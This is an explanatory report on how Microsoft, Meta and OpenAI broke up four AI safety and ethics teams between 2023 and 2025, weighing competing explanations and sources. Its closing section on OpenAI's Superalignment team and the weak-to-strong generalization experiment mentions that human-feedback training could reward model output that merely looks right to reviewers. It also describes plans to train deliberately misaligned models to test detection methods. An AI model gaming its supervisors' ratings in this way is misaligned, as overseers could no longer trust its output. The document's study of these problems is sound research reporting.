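# The breakup of AI safety and ethics teams at OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, 2023–2025

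## The four teams and the explanations for their end

Most large developers of artificial intelligence employ people to keep the technology from doing harm. Some check chatbots for biased answers before release, and others study how to control AI systems that don't exist yet. Between March 2023 and October 2024, three companies broke up four such teams. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team, Meta split up its Responsible AI team, and OpenAI ended its Superalignment team and, five months later, its AGI Readiness team. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

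Dissolution here means that a team ended as a unit, whether its members lost their jobs or moved elsewhere in the company. Critics saw the same pattern in all four dissolutions, with companies racing to sell AI and taking people and chips away from safety. The companies replied that they were moving safety work closer to the people who build the systems.

### Why a company that sells AI pays for safety work

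Part of the explanation is commercial. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a newsletter report from March 2023, says that Microsoft's ethics and society team warned colleagues in a 2022 memo that a new image generator could imitate working artists closely enough to damage the company's brand. Avoiding lawsuits is another motive. Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, a digest of reporting by Business Insider, quotes an insider who said the Responsible AI team's later job was to make sure that Meta broke no laws and did not "get sued again".

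OpenAI gave a different kind of reason in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which said that AI systems much smarter than people could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. It also said that developers currently train models to behave well by having humans judge their output, and that humans cannot reliably judge the output of something much smarter than themselves. A company that expects to build such a system needs a better method for its own use, whatever its customers want.

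When Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, resigned, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that commercial incentives encourage some safety, but that it is irresponsible to rely on them for risks that are novel, diffuse, or unlikely but enormous. A company bears only part of the damage it might cause. Companies also cannot verify how careful their rivals are, so each assumes that the others will cut corners and feels pressure to do the same. Brundage applied this argument to biased output in current products as well as to future catastrophes.

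Besides the expense of salaries, a safety team that does its job creates problems for its employer. Its members have to tell colleagues who are about to release a product to slow down, and the risks they write down can come up later in court.

### Two kinds of safety work

Responsible-AI work means finding and reducing harms in products that a company is building or selling. Meta (2023) listed typical examples in its account of the team's year: preventing bias in ad delivery systems, balancing privacy against fairness, and giving people more control over what they see.

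Long-horizon safety work means research and planning for risks from AI systems that do not exist yet, with results expected years ahead. OpenAI's Superalignment team is the clearest case. Its goal was to solve, within four years, the alignment of systems much smarter than humans. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to run many copies of it on the problem. OpenAI itself described the team as an addition to its existing work on the safety of ChatGPT and on harms such as bias and disinformation.

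Only OpenAI's two teams fit the long-horizon description. Microsoft's and Meta's teams mostly did responsible-AI work. Microsoft's staff showed product designers how to apply the company's AI principles, partly through a role-playing game called Judgment Call. Some of them described their specialty as long-term thinking, but they considered the social effects of products already on the way to market. AGI Readiness is a slightly mixed case, because Brundage's groups had earlier started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that by 2024 his remit had narrowed to a possible superhuman AGI.

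The difference between responsible-AI work and long-horizon work limits what can be concluded from these cases. If Microsoft and Meta sacrificed responsible-AI work to their product plans, long-horizon work may well be even more vulnerable, since it produces nothing to sell for years. But that is an inference, and only the two OpenAI cases provide direct evidence for or against it.

### The four cases

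The news site The Information cited an internal post in its report on Meta's team, which Verdict and Kaur, writing for Reuters, relayed. For Superalignment, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) included OpenAI's confirmation, and Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported what happened to the staff.

| Team | Purpose | Peak size | End | What happened to its members | Best source |
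|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society | Helping product teams put the company's AI principles into practice | About 30 (2020) | 6 March 2023 | Most reassigned in October 2022; the last seven or so laid off | Platformer, with audio of an internal meeting |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Understanding and preventing harms from Meta's AI | Nearly 40 (second-hand figure, year unknown) | November 2023 | Most reassigned to the generative AI team, the rest to AI infrastructure; some laid off earlier in 2023 | Internal post, through Kaur and Verdict |
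| OpenAI, Superalignment | Aligning AI systems much smarter than humans | Unknown (about 25 at the end) | 17 May 2024 (date of the report) | Both leaders resigned; the remaining 25 or so reassigned | Kahn for the staff, Bloomberg for the decision |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Advising executives and the board on how ready OpenAI and the world are for AGI | Unknown | 23 October 2024 (announcement) | Leader resigned; economists moved to the new chief economist, the others to various teams | Brundage |

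Meta's peak figure is the least reliable number here. Benzinga published it in an article produced partly with AI tools, which also gives an estimate of 25 for the team's size before the breakup. Readers also confuse the team with Meta's Responsible Innovation team, a separate group of about two dozen that the company disbanded in September 2022, as Fortune (2022) reported. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules that the ethics and society team used to translate for designers.

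As far as anyone has reported, only Microsoft's dissolution of its team directly put people out of work. For the other three teams, what matters is what the reassigned people did next, which is much harder to find out than the number of jobs lost.

### Five explanations, and what each predicts

Critics say that **competition from products** ended the teams, because chips and engineers are scarce and those working on a chatbot are not available for alignment experiments. If the critics are right, managers should have refused requests for compute (the processing capacity, mostly on specialized chips called GPUs, that companies use to train, run and study models) and moved safety staff into product groups, and they should have done so around launches. There are signs of this competition at all three companies. John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, told the ethics and society team that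 pressure from the top to get OpenAI's models to customers was "very very high". Kaur reported that Meta was diverting resources to generative AI. At OpenAI, Kahn's sources said that leaders repeatedly turned down the Superalignment team's requests for GPUs, despite a public pledge of 20% of the compute that the company had secured by July 2023.

A product launch close to a team's breakup is weak evidence about why the team ended, because a company that launches products often will have a launch near almost any reorganization. Meta showed new video tools on 16 November 2023 and broke up its team within days, but it had also released advertising tools in October. A refused request for chips is far better evidence, though probably only for Superalignment, since reviewing products for bias takes mostly staff time.

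Another possible explanation is **the loss of a sponsor or a leadership conflict**. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired chief executive Sam Altman, and the staff rebelled until he returned. Ilya Sutskever, co-leader of Superalignment, had voted for the firing and never came back to work. Fortune (2024) described the safety of OpenAI's technology as a point of contention between board members and others at the company. If this explanation is right, the team's problems should have begun with the conflict. Five of Kahn's sources said that problems with compute worsened after November 2023, while one said that they had plagued the team from the start. On both accounts, the problems existed before the conflict.

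This explanation also depends partly on the previous one. Kahn's sources valued Sutskever because he had the standing to argue for the team's share of compute, which the team needed only because others wanted that compute too. Meta's team also lost a senior figure. Meta (2022) announced in June of that year that Jerome Pesenti, who had built its AI organization, would leave, and that Responsible AI would join the Social Impact team. But the breakup came seventeen months later, which is a long delay if his exit caused it.

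If **company-wide cost cutting** explains the end of the teams, there should be similar cuts elsewhere, including in teams that have nothing to do with safety. Tech companies had laid off more than 300,000 people since 2022, including around 10,000 at Microsoft, according to *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023). Twitter and the Amazon-owned streaming service Twitch cut their ethical-AI teams in the same months. The Financial Times also listed Google, which called the claims inaccurate. Nobody has published figures showing whether safety teams lost more than their share. The timing at Microsoft counts slightly against cost cutting, because the ethics and society team shrank to about seven people in October 2022, three months before the mass layoffs. In the remarks Platformer published, Montgomery blamed the hurry to ship and did not mention budgets. Cost cutting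 is a weak explanation at OpenAI, which had just raised $6.6 billion when AGI Readiness ended.

All three companies have offered some version of embedding, which means placing safety staff inside product or research groups instead of in a central team with its own leader and budget. If managers sincerely believed embedding works better, the same people should have kept working on the same topics, with equal or larger budgets. Meta's case is somewhat more credible because the company was already complaining in June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, that its centralized AI organization was hard to integrate deeply with products. In TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, the analyst Kashyap Kompella thought embedding would help ethics staff and engineers understand each other better, although he also wanted a separate layer for legal and compliance oversight.

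Moving staff into product teams makes the most sense for responsible-AI work, because the engineers who run an ad system are the ones who can fix its bias. Long-term work has no product team to join, and OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the Superalignment group across its research efforts. Company headcounts don't show whether this worked. Microsoft told Bove that "hundreds" of its employees work on AI ethics, but that doesn't establish whether anyone took over the work of the team's last seven members.

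The last explanation is that **the leader chose to leave**. In that case, we would expect the leader to say so and the work to move outside the company. Brundage fits this explanation. He wrote that he wanted more freedom to publish and more independence, and he planned to start or join a nonprofit. Meyer guessed at an unstated reason, that OpenAI had gradually given parts of Brundage's portfolio to newly hired senior staff. Jan Leike, the other leader of Superalignment, also chose to leave, but he said this was because safety had lost out to products, which fits the first explanation. A resignation also doesn't explain why a team ends, because companies usually replace leaders who leave. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization* relayed that OpenAI had named a successor, John Schulman, to lead its alignment research, but the company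 still dissolved the team.

Michael Bennett of Northeastern University offered TechTarget another explanation, suggesting that Meta expected binding AI rules within a year and saw less use for in-house ethicists. The Decoder considered whether OpenAI's managers had decided that the far-future danger was overblown. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI researcher, held a similar view, but The Decoder pointed out that recent statements about AGI by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman contradicted this explanation of OpenAI's decision.

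Several of these explanations can hold at once, as Bennett said of Meta's possible reasons. A company under pressure to save money may come to believe in embedding because it frees engineers for the next product. So the useful evidence in each case is whatever one explanation predicts and the others do not. Larger safety budgets after a dissolution would favour embedding over the other explanations. If a company with plenty of cash refused its safety team compute, that would suggest competition from products rather than cost cutting.

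### Which sources deserve the most trust

Recordings and internal documents rank first as evidence because people made them before there was a public dispute to win. The recording of Montgomery's meeting is the best example. The post announcing the breakup of Meta's team also belongs here, though the public has it only through journalists. A recording proves only what a manager told his staff, and a manager delivering bad news has reason to blame his superiors. A public document such as OpenAI's 2023 announcement proves that the company made a promise, but not that it kept it.

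Sworn testimony ranks next, since a witness who lies risks prosecution. The main source is the 2026 trial in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of betraying its charitable mission. Mira Murati, its former technology chief, testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" among executives, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her testimony bears on the leadership-conflict explanation, but she is not a neutral witness on compute, because Kahn's sources placed her among those who decided on the refused requests. AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reported that the judge told the lawyers this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The jury's rejection of the suit, reported by Tabios (2026) in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI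 and Sam Altman*, therefore does not help explain why the safety teams ended.

Signed statements, such as Leike's posts and Brundage's essay, rank below testimony as evidence, but their writers staked their reputations on them. Staff who left OpenAI before the summer of 2024 also risked losing their shares in the company if they criticized it, so Leike risked more by criticizing OpenAI than he would have by praising it. But he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. Brundage thanked Altman, among others, for comments on a draft of his essay, and those comments may partly explain its mild tone.

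Anonymous accounts rank fourth. Kahn's half-dozen sources had good reason to withhold their names because they feared for their jobs or their equity, and they agreed on the central claim that the team never received anything near 20%. But readers cannot tell whether the sources saw the refusals themselves or heard about them from the same colleagues.

Company statements rank last as evidence of why a team ended, because the company has the most to gain from a flattering explanation and, in these cases, gave almost no figures that anyone could check. A company does know its own budgets better than any former employee, and its account would rank much higher if it published a breakdown of safety spending before and after it dissolved the team.

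## Microsoft's ethics and society team and Meta's Responsible AI team

Microsoft adopted a set of AI principles in 2018, but its product designers often couldn't tell what the principles required of them. The ethics and society team explained the principles to them and, as a former member told Platformer, wrote rules where none existed. At its largest, in 2020, the team had roughly 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In its role-playing game, Judgment Call, designers imagined the harm an AI product might do and discussed it while they could still change the design. The game was part of a larger "responsible innovation toolkit" that the team posted publicly.

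By 2022 the team had turned to the risks of OpenAI's technology, which Microsoft was building into one product after another.

### The memo on Bing Image Creator

The best-documented piece of that work is a 2022 memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to generate pictures from text descriptions. Testers had found that prompts containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images almost impossible to tell apart from the artist's own work. In the memo, the team predicted complaints from artists and bad publicity for Microsoft. It also objected to OpenAI's terms of service, which that year gave users full ownership of the images they generated. The team thought it ethically suspect to tell people that they owned a picture that replicated someone else's. It added that few artists had probably agreed to let anyone train AI on their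 work.

Platformer reported that the team's proposals included blocking prompts that named living artists and building a marketplace that offered an artist's own work to anyone who searched for that artist's name. According to employees, Microsoft did neither and released the tool in a handful of test countries in October 2022. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to more work by its responsible AI team. Both accounts can be true, since Microsoft may have made some other change. Outsiders could look for the two changes the employees described, but Microsoft's reply, as Platformer relayed it, did not specify any changes.

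Getty Images raised a similar concern about training data in February 2023, when it sued Stability AI, which makes a competing image generator, for improperly using more than 12 million of Getty's pictures. Microsoft wasn't the defendant, so the lawsuit doesn't show that ignoring the proposals harmed the company. Microsoft did later address part of the problem. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) describes talks with publishers and creators since early 2023 and new controls that let website owners limit how Microsoft uses their content. Those controls help newspapers more than painters whose names people type into prompts.

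The memo also poses a problem for defenders of central ethics teams. The team was still a central unit when it made its proposals, but Microsoft launched the product without adopting them. The team could warn and persuade, but nothing its former members told Platformer suggests it could hold back a release. If so, the team Microsoft later lost had only an advisory role.

### The recorded meeting

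In October 2022, the month the image tool launched, Microsoft cut the team to roughly seven people in a reorganization. Platformer gave no figure for the months just before, so some of the decline from 30 may have come earlier. John Montgomery, corporate vice president of AI, met with the team afterwards, and Platformer obtained audio of the meeting.

Montgomery said the "very very high" pressure came from chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, who wanted to get OpenAI's newest models, and the ones after those, to customers very quickly. Because of this, much of the team would move to other parts of the company. One employee asked him to reconsider, saying that the team had always cared about Microsoft's negative effects on society and that those effects were significant. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," Montgomery answered, because the pressures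 would stay the same.

In reply to questions, he also said that the team would not disappear but was "evolving". More of the work would happen inside the product teams, and the "central hub" would give up some of its abilities and responsibilities.

In one meeting, Montgomery cited both competitive pressure over products and the move to embed ethics staff in product teams. His use of the two explanations suggests that the pressure mattered more. When the employee asked him to reverse the decision, he talked about pressure rather than arguing that ethics staff do better work inside product teams. He brought up embedding when the conversation turned to what would become of the team.

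Microsoft was already in a hurry before ChatGPT's success, since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, after the reorganization. Microsoft had a lot of money at stake. When it relaunched Bing with AI in early 2023, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year in revenue.

The recording covers only the October transfers, however. The remaining members had begun to work on what might happen when Microsoft released OpenAI-based tools worldwide, but they struggled to carry out their plans with so few people. On 6 March 2023 Montgomery called them to an online meeting, where they learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. Platformer did not report what reason he gave that day. *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (Mackie, 2023) attributed the elimination largely to pressure from Nadella and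 Scott, but this applies Montgomery's explanation for the October transfers to layoffs five months later. It may well be correct, but another obvious possible cause is the 10,000 job cuts that Microsoft had announced in January. Mackie pointed out that Microsoft sometimes eliminated whole teams in those cuts, including the ones behind two products unrelated to AI ethics, the virtual-reality social platform AltspaceVR and the Mixed Reality Toolkit.

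### Microsoft's reply and its own figures

Microsoft told Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its AI principles into practice. In a longer statement to Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, a spokesperson said that growing investment had sometimes meant "adjusting team structures to be more effective", and that the Office of Responsible AI had grown in scale and scope. Neither statement included a headcount.

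On 1 May 2023, eight weeks after the layoffs, Microsoft reported in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) that nearly 350 people were working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its Responsible AI Program* (2023), Microsoft also confirmed that it had dissolved its ethics and society team, and it promised to hire more people and assign more staff to responsible AI full time.

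By its own figures, Microsoft kept that promise. Its 2024 transparency report put the number of people working on responsible AI at over 400 after the second half of 2023. More than half of them worked full time, which means over 200 full-time staff, up from 129.

The growth came partly from reassignment. The total rose by fewer than 60 people while the full-time group rose by more than 70, so the number of part-timers fell, most likely because some of them went full time. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) also reported that the added members included existing employees as well as new hires. Moving part-timers to full-time work does add hours spent on responsible AI, but the figures don't show that Microsoft hired that many specialists.

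In its critique *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), the advocacy group Center for AI Policy compared Microsoft's responsible AI headcount with its total AI workforce. The group guessed that the 400 people, many of them part time, were equivalent to about 300 full-time employees. It divided that by an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees in March 2023 and concluded that at most about 4% of Microsoft's AI staff worked on responsible AI. The calculation is crude, partly because Microsoft's 400 include people in policy and sales whom the outside estimate may have left out. Testing whether products were crowding out ethics work would also require the same percentage for 2021 or 2022.

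The new staff's roles only partly fit Montgomery's explanation. In its 2024 report, Microsoft wrote that it had added "champions", employees inside engineering groups who help their colleagues follow the rules, which was the embedding Montgomery had promised. It had over 140 of them, more than 50 of whom had joined in 2023. But in the same year that it closed the ethics and society team, Microsoft also enlarged other central teams. It reported adding full-time staff for centralized infrastructure, for checking whether products were ready to launch, and for red teaming its own systems.

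This suggests that Microsoft still thought central teams could work, but it seems to have wanted them to test nearly finished products and clear them for release. The ethics and society team had asked less convenient questions earlier in development, such as whether a product should let users imitate living artists at all.

Parts of the old team's job have since reappeared. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a central office working with accountable vice presidents, division leads and champions throughout the company. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), product teams now get guidance that translates policy into instructions engineers can use, along with direct access to experts, which is close to what the former employee described to Platformer. A program that the Office of Responsible AI launched in 2025 gives early advice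 on new capabilities that formal policy may not cover yet. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release. It also handled more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses", nearly a quarter of all such cases since 2019. Sensitive uses are those that could affect someone's legal status, cause serious injury or restrict human rights.

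These are counts of activity, and they go up whenever Microsoft ships more AI products. They don't show how often a review changed or stopped a product. Microsoft listed headcount growth among its key takeaways in 2024, but included no headcount in its 2025 and 2026 lists. The claim that responsible-AI staff were increasing therefore holds for 2023. None of these figures predates May 2023, so they cannot confirm six years of growth.

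Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Kevin Scott, one of the two executives whose pressure Montgomery cited, lead the Responsible AI Council, the company's senior internal body on the subject, according to its transparency reports. This could mean that responsible AI gets attention at the top of the company, but it also means that an executive who was pushing for speed helps decide how much caution is enough.

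### Meta's cuts, from 2022 to November 2023

Meta began closing teams of this kind before companies were racing to sell generative AI. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, had set up its Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to look for harms to society from the company's products, including Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The team of about two dozen people included engineers and ethics experts, and consulted outside privacy specialists, academics and users. In 2021 Stewart published a blog post on why she was optimistic about its work. In September 2022 news outlets reported that Meta had disbanded the team. Most members would get other roles, but the company did not guarantee everyone a job, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022). Meta said that it remained committed to the team's objectives.

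Meta was under financial strain. In July 2022 it had reported its first fall in revenue since going public a decade earlier, and its shares had lost more than half their value since January. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already said that teams would shrink.

The Responsible AI team survived that round. When Meta gave product groups control of its AI systems in June 2022, it argued that central teams are limited when "the last mile" is too far for the product teams that have to use their work (Meta, 2022). It moved the teams working on ads, recommendations and user protection into product engineering, but kept Responsible AI as a single team and moved it to Social Impact. So the decentralization plan does not by itself explain the later breakup.

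In February 2023 Meta formed a new group to build generative AI products. In March it announced 10,000 job cuts, in addition to the more than 11,000 of the previous November, as Mackie noted. At some point that year it laid off part of the Responsible AI team, according to TechTarget. The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* mentions a series of shake-ups within the team before the split.

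In November 2023 The Information reported, citing an internal post, that Meta was splitting up what remained of its Responsible AI team. Most members went to the generative AI group. The rest went to AI infrastructure, which works on the systems and tools for developing and running AI products. Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesman, said the changes would let the company "better scale to meet our future needs" and that the former members would continue to support responsible-AI work across Meta.

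Verdict and Kaur, both relaying The Information's story, reported that Meta made the move as it put more resources into generative AI. Outsiders can't tell whether the phrase about resources, which sounds like an admission, is Meta's own or a reporter's summary. Carvill didn't mention any trade-off between safety and products in the remarks that journalists quoted.

### What became of the work at Meta

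Carvill's promise included no headcount, budget or named person in charge, so it was hard to hold Meta to it. Outsiders can still follow what happened to the groups that took in the staff and how Meta changed its checks on new products.

In May 2025 Meta divided its AI organization into a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* reported that the aim was to release products faster and that Meta was cutting no jobs. Former Responsible AI staff who were still working on generative AI would have been in their second reorganization in eighteen months. The duties Axios listed for the two units, from the Meta AI assistant to the Llama models, included no responsible-AI work, although a short news item could easily omit it. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, wrote in his memo that he wanted each organization to have more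 ownership and to depend less on other teams. Needing an outside reviewer's approval for a product is that sort of dependency, whether or not Cox had reviewers in mind.

Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division in October 2025, according to press reports. The affected units included AI infrastructure, where part of the Responsible AI team had moved in 2023. It is unclear how many former team members, if any, lost their jobs.

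Meta's widest-reaching change was to its privacy and integrity reviews, in which staff considered whether a new feature might violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. People had done almost all of these reviews. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* reported, from internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of all its risk assessments. According to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*, product teams would fill in a questionnaire and an AI system would assess the risk. People inside Meta saw the plan as a win for product developers.

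Meta told Fortune (2025) that it used technology to make low-risk decisions more consistent and kept human experts for new or complex issues. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" by NPR in a discussion with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Meta said the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews.

The two sides may disagree less than it seems. If nine in ten reviews concern trivial changes, Meta could automate those and keep its experts for the rest. But according to documents NPR reviewed, Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, and it is hard to see how those subjects count as low-risk. However, Meta was only considering this, which is far from doing it.

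Meta also said that products in the European Union would keep a separate review process, which looks like a response to stricter European law. If so, regulation is providing some of the oversight that an internal ethics team might otherwise provide.

This is evidence about how Meta weighs human judgment of possible harm against how fast its developers work. It doesn't directly show what happened to the Responsible AI team's work, because Meta's privacy and integrity reviews were a separate process.

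### Whether embedding worked

Montgomery and Meta argued for embedding ethics staff in product teams because the engineers who could act on a central team's memo work in another part of the company and have other priorities. The Bing Image Creator memo supports this argument, since someone inside the image team might have had a better chance of getting a filter on artists' names into the product.

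But a person embedded in one product team looks after one product. Whether users should own images that imitate somebody's style involved OpenAI's terms of service, Microsoft's brand and a whole profession outside the company, and a single product team probably wouldn't have taken all of that on. One of the Microsoft employees told Platformer that the closure left a gap in the overall design of AI products. Joanna Bryson, professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that Microsoft had embedded ethical principles across its organization when she visited some years earlier, and she believed that it had meant well. But she doubted that the arrangement would be stable in the long run without the extra team at the center. Product teams can also lack expertise. A former Meta employee, speaking about the automated reviews, told NPR that engineers aren't privacy experts.

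Microsoft has champions in its engineering groups and a central office that reviews the riskier uses. Its 2024 report described red teaming of high-risk generative products by experts independent of the product team. Employees now also fill out a short factual questionnaire, and software sends them the requirements that apply to their product. At Meta, by contrast, the software would mostly give the approval itself, according to NPR.

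Bryson's worry applies more to Meta than to Microsoft. Microsoft kept a central group and later enlarged it. Meta dispersed its specialists, and eighteen months later it was planning to base most of its checks on answers from the teams that wanted to release the products.

### What cost cutting can and cannot explain

Of the five explanations, competition from products best fits the transfers at Microsoft in October 2022, because the manager who announced them gave it as his reason when he was not speaking publicly. Embedding was part of his plan, and Microsoft carried out some of it. Cost cutting explains little, since moving people to other jobs in the same company does not save on salaries.

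The reasons for the March 2023 layoffs are less clear. The layoffs were part of a company-wide round that also ended teams unrelated to ethics, so general cost cutting could explain them. But the October transfers had already cut the team to about seven people, and a team that small is easier to eliminate than one of 30. Most likely, product pressure shrank the team and the budget round then ended it, although the second part is a guess because nobody has published the reasons for that decision.

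Competition from products and embedding could each explain Meta's November 2023 breakup of its Responsible AI team, but the evidence for both is weaker than at Microsoft. Most of the staff moved to the group building the company's new products, which is consistent with either explanation. Knowing what they worked on there would show which explanation is right, but Meta hasn't said. Cost cutting is a good explanation for the team's layoffs earlier that year but a poor one for the breakup, because the remaining members kept their jobs.

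Cost cutting explains the end of Responsible Innovation in 2022 better than the AI race does, because Meta's revenue was falling, it had no generative AI group yet, and it was shrinking teams in general. Since Meta had already closed an ethics team without that pressure, critics should be a little more careful about blaming the race for what happened in 2023. Cost cutting is not much of a defence for the company, though, because managers who have to save money still choose where to save it, and a team whose job is to find problems with the products brings in no revenue.

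## OpenAI's Superalignment team, July 2023 to May 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, a problem nobody had run into yet. The team lasted about ten months. The ethics staff at Microsoft and Meta, by contrast, looked for harm in products that people were already using or soon would be.

### The problem and the plan

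Companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers from a model, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the team's main published experiment, gave the example of a future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted or whether it was safe to run. Training the model on their ratings would reward code that merely looked right to them.

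OpenAI gave the team until mid-2027 and put Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge. Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, made the team's work his main research focus. Leike was the head of alignment, and his group had earlier used RLHF to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Leike tweeted that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). So when OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, it also broke up most of the alignment group it had before July 2023.

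OpenAI expected to need three things before it could trust the automated researcher at the center of its plan. The first was a way to train models on tasks that people can't judge, partly by having AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, which researchers call scalable oversight. The second was an automated search for bad behaviour and for troubling patterns inside the model. The third was a test in which OpenAI would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them. OpenAI said a solution would have to come with evidence that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

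Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as thezvi, welcomed the money and the focus in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* but was deeply skeptical that the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier. One difficulty is that OpenAI would have to trust the automated researcher before relying on its findings about which AI systems to trust. In the week the team ended, forecasters on Metaculus gave OpenAI a 3% chance of announcing by the end of June 2027 that it had solved the problem. That was only two points lower than at the start of the week, so they had expected failure even with the team in place.

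### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Superhuman models did not exist in 2023, so Burns and colleagues tested supervision with a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman model.

The researchers first trained the small model on a task with correct answers, then had it label new examples. Some of those labels were wrong because the small model wasn't very good. The researchers then trained the large model on these labels and tested it against the correct answers. For comparison, they trained a copy of the large model on correct labels. That copy's score was the ceiling, roughly the best the large model could do.

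Their measure, performance gap recovered, expresses how far the large model got towards its ceiling:

performance gap recovered = (large model's score with weak labels − small model's score) ÷ (ceiling score − small model's score)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of the test questions right, and the large model would get 90% if trained on correct labels. If the large model scores 75% after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap, a value of 0.5. A value of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and a value of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

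It isn't obvious why the value should ever be above 0, since training pushes the large model to copy the labels, errors included, and with unlimited data it should copy them perfectly. Burns and colleagues suggested that the large model has already learned the relevant concept from its initial training on text. If it already represents the difference between a friendly review and a hostile one, the labels only have to indicate which difference matters. Consistent with this, larger models copied the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

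The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in initial training as the smallest. The tests covered language tasks, finding the best move in chess puzzles, and reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of several ChatGPT answers people will prefer, and RLHF uses its predictions to train the chatbot.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training on weak labels | What helped |
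|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest models | An added training term that lets the model disagree with the labels: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest model |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; sometimes over 40% when the two models were closer in size | Training models of intermediate size in turn, each on labels from the one before |
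| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences: roughly 10 to 20 points more |

The added term in the language tasks rewards the large model for keeping its own confident predictions when they conflict with the labels. With this term, a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, could bring GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5's performance. But none of the methods worked on every task. Using models of intermediate size as steps, which helped in chess, did little for the language tasks and nothing for reward modelling.

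The results were weakest for reward models, which companies already use to align chatbots and which mattered most for the team's purpose. On that task, the large model recovered only a tenth of the gap. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. This supported OpenAI's reason for creating the team, though the same experiment also suggested that a fix might be possible.

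### What the experiment leaves open

Kahn overstated the paper's result by describing it as getting a less powerful model to "control" a more powerful one. The experiment measured how many questions the more powerful model answered correctly after learning from the weaker one. No model in the experiment tried to resist or deceive its supervisor.

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why the results may be too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may copy human errors much more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's errors. Second, the initial training text contained a great deal of human work on similar tasks, including simple science questions like those in one of the tests. Superhuman skills won't appear in that text, so they may be harder to draw out. To check the second concern, the researchers ran a small trial with image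 models whose initial training included no labels, and the strong model still did much better than its weak supervisor.

The researchers also repeatedly checked their methods against the correct answers during development, which nobody could do with a real superhuman system. They reduced the problem by not using GPT-4 or about half of the language tasks until development was finished.

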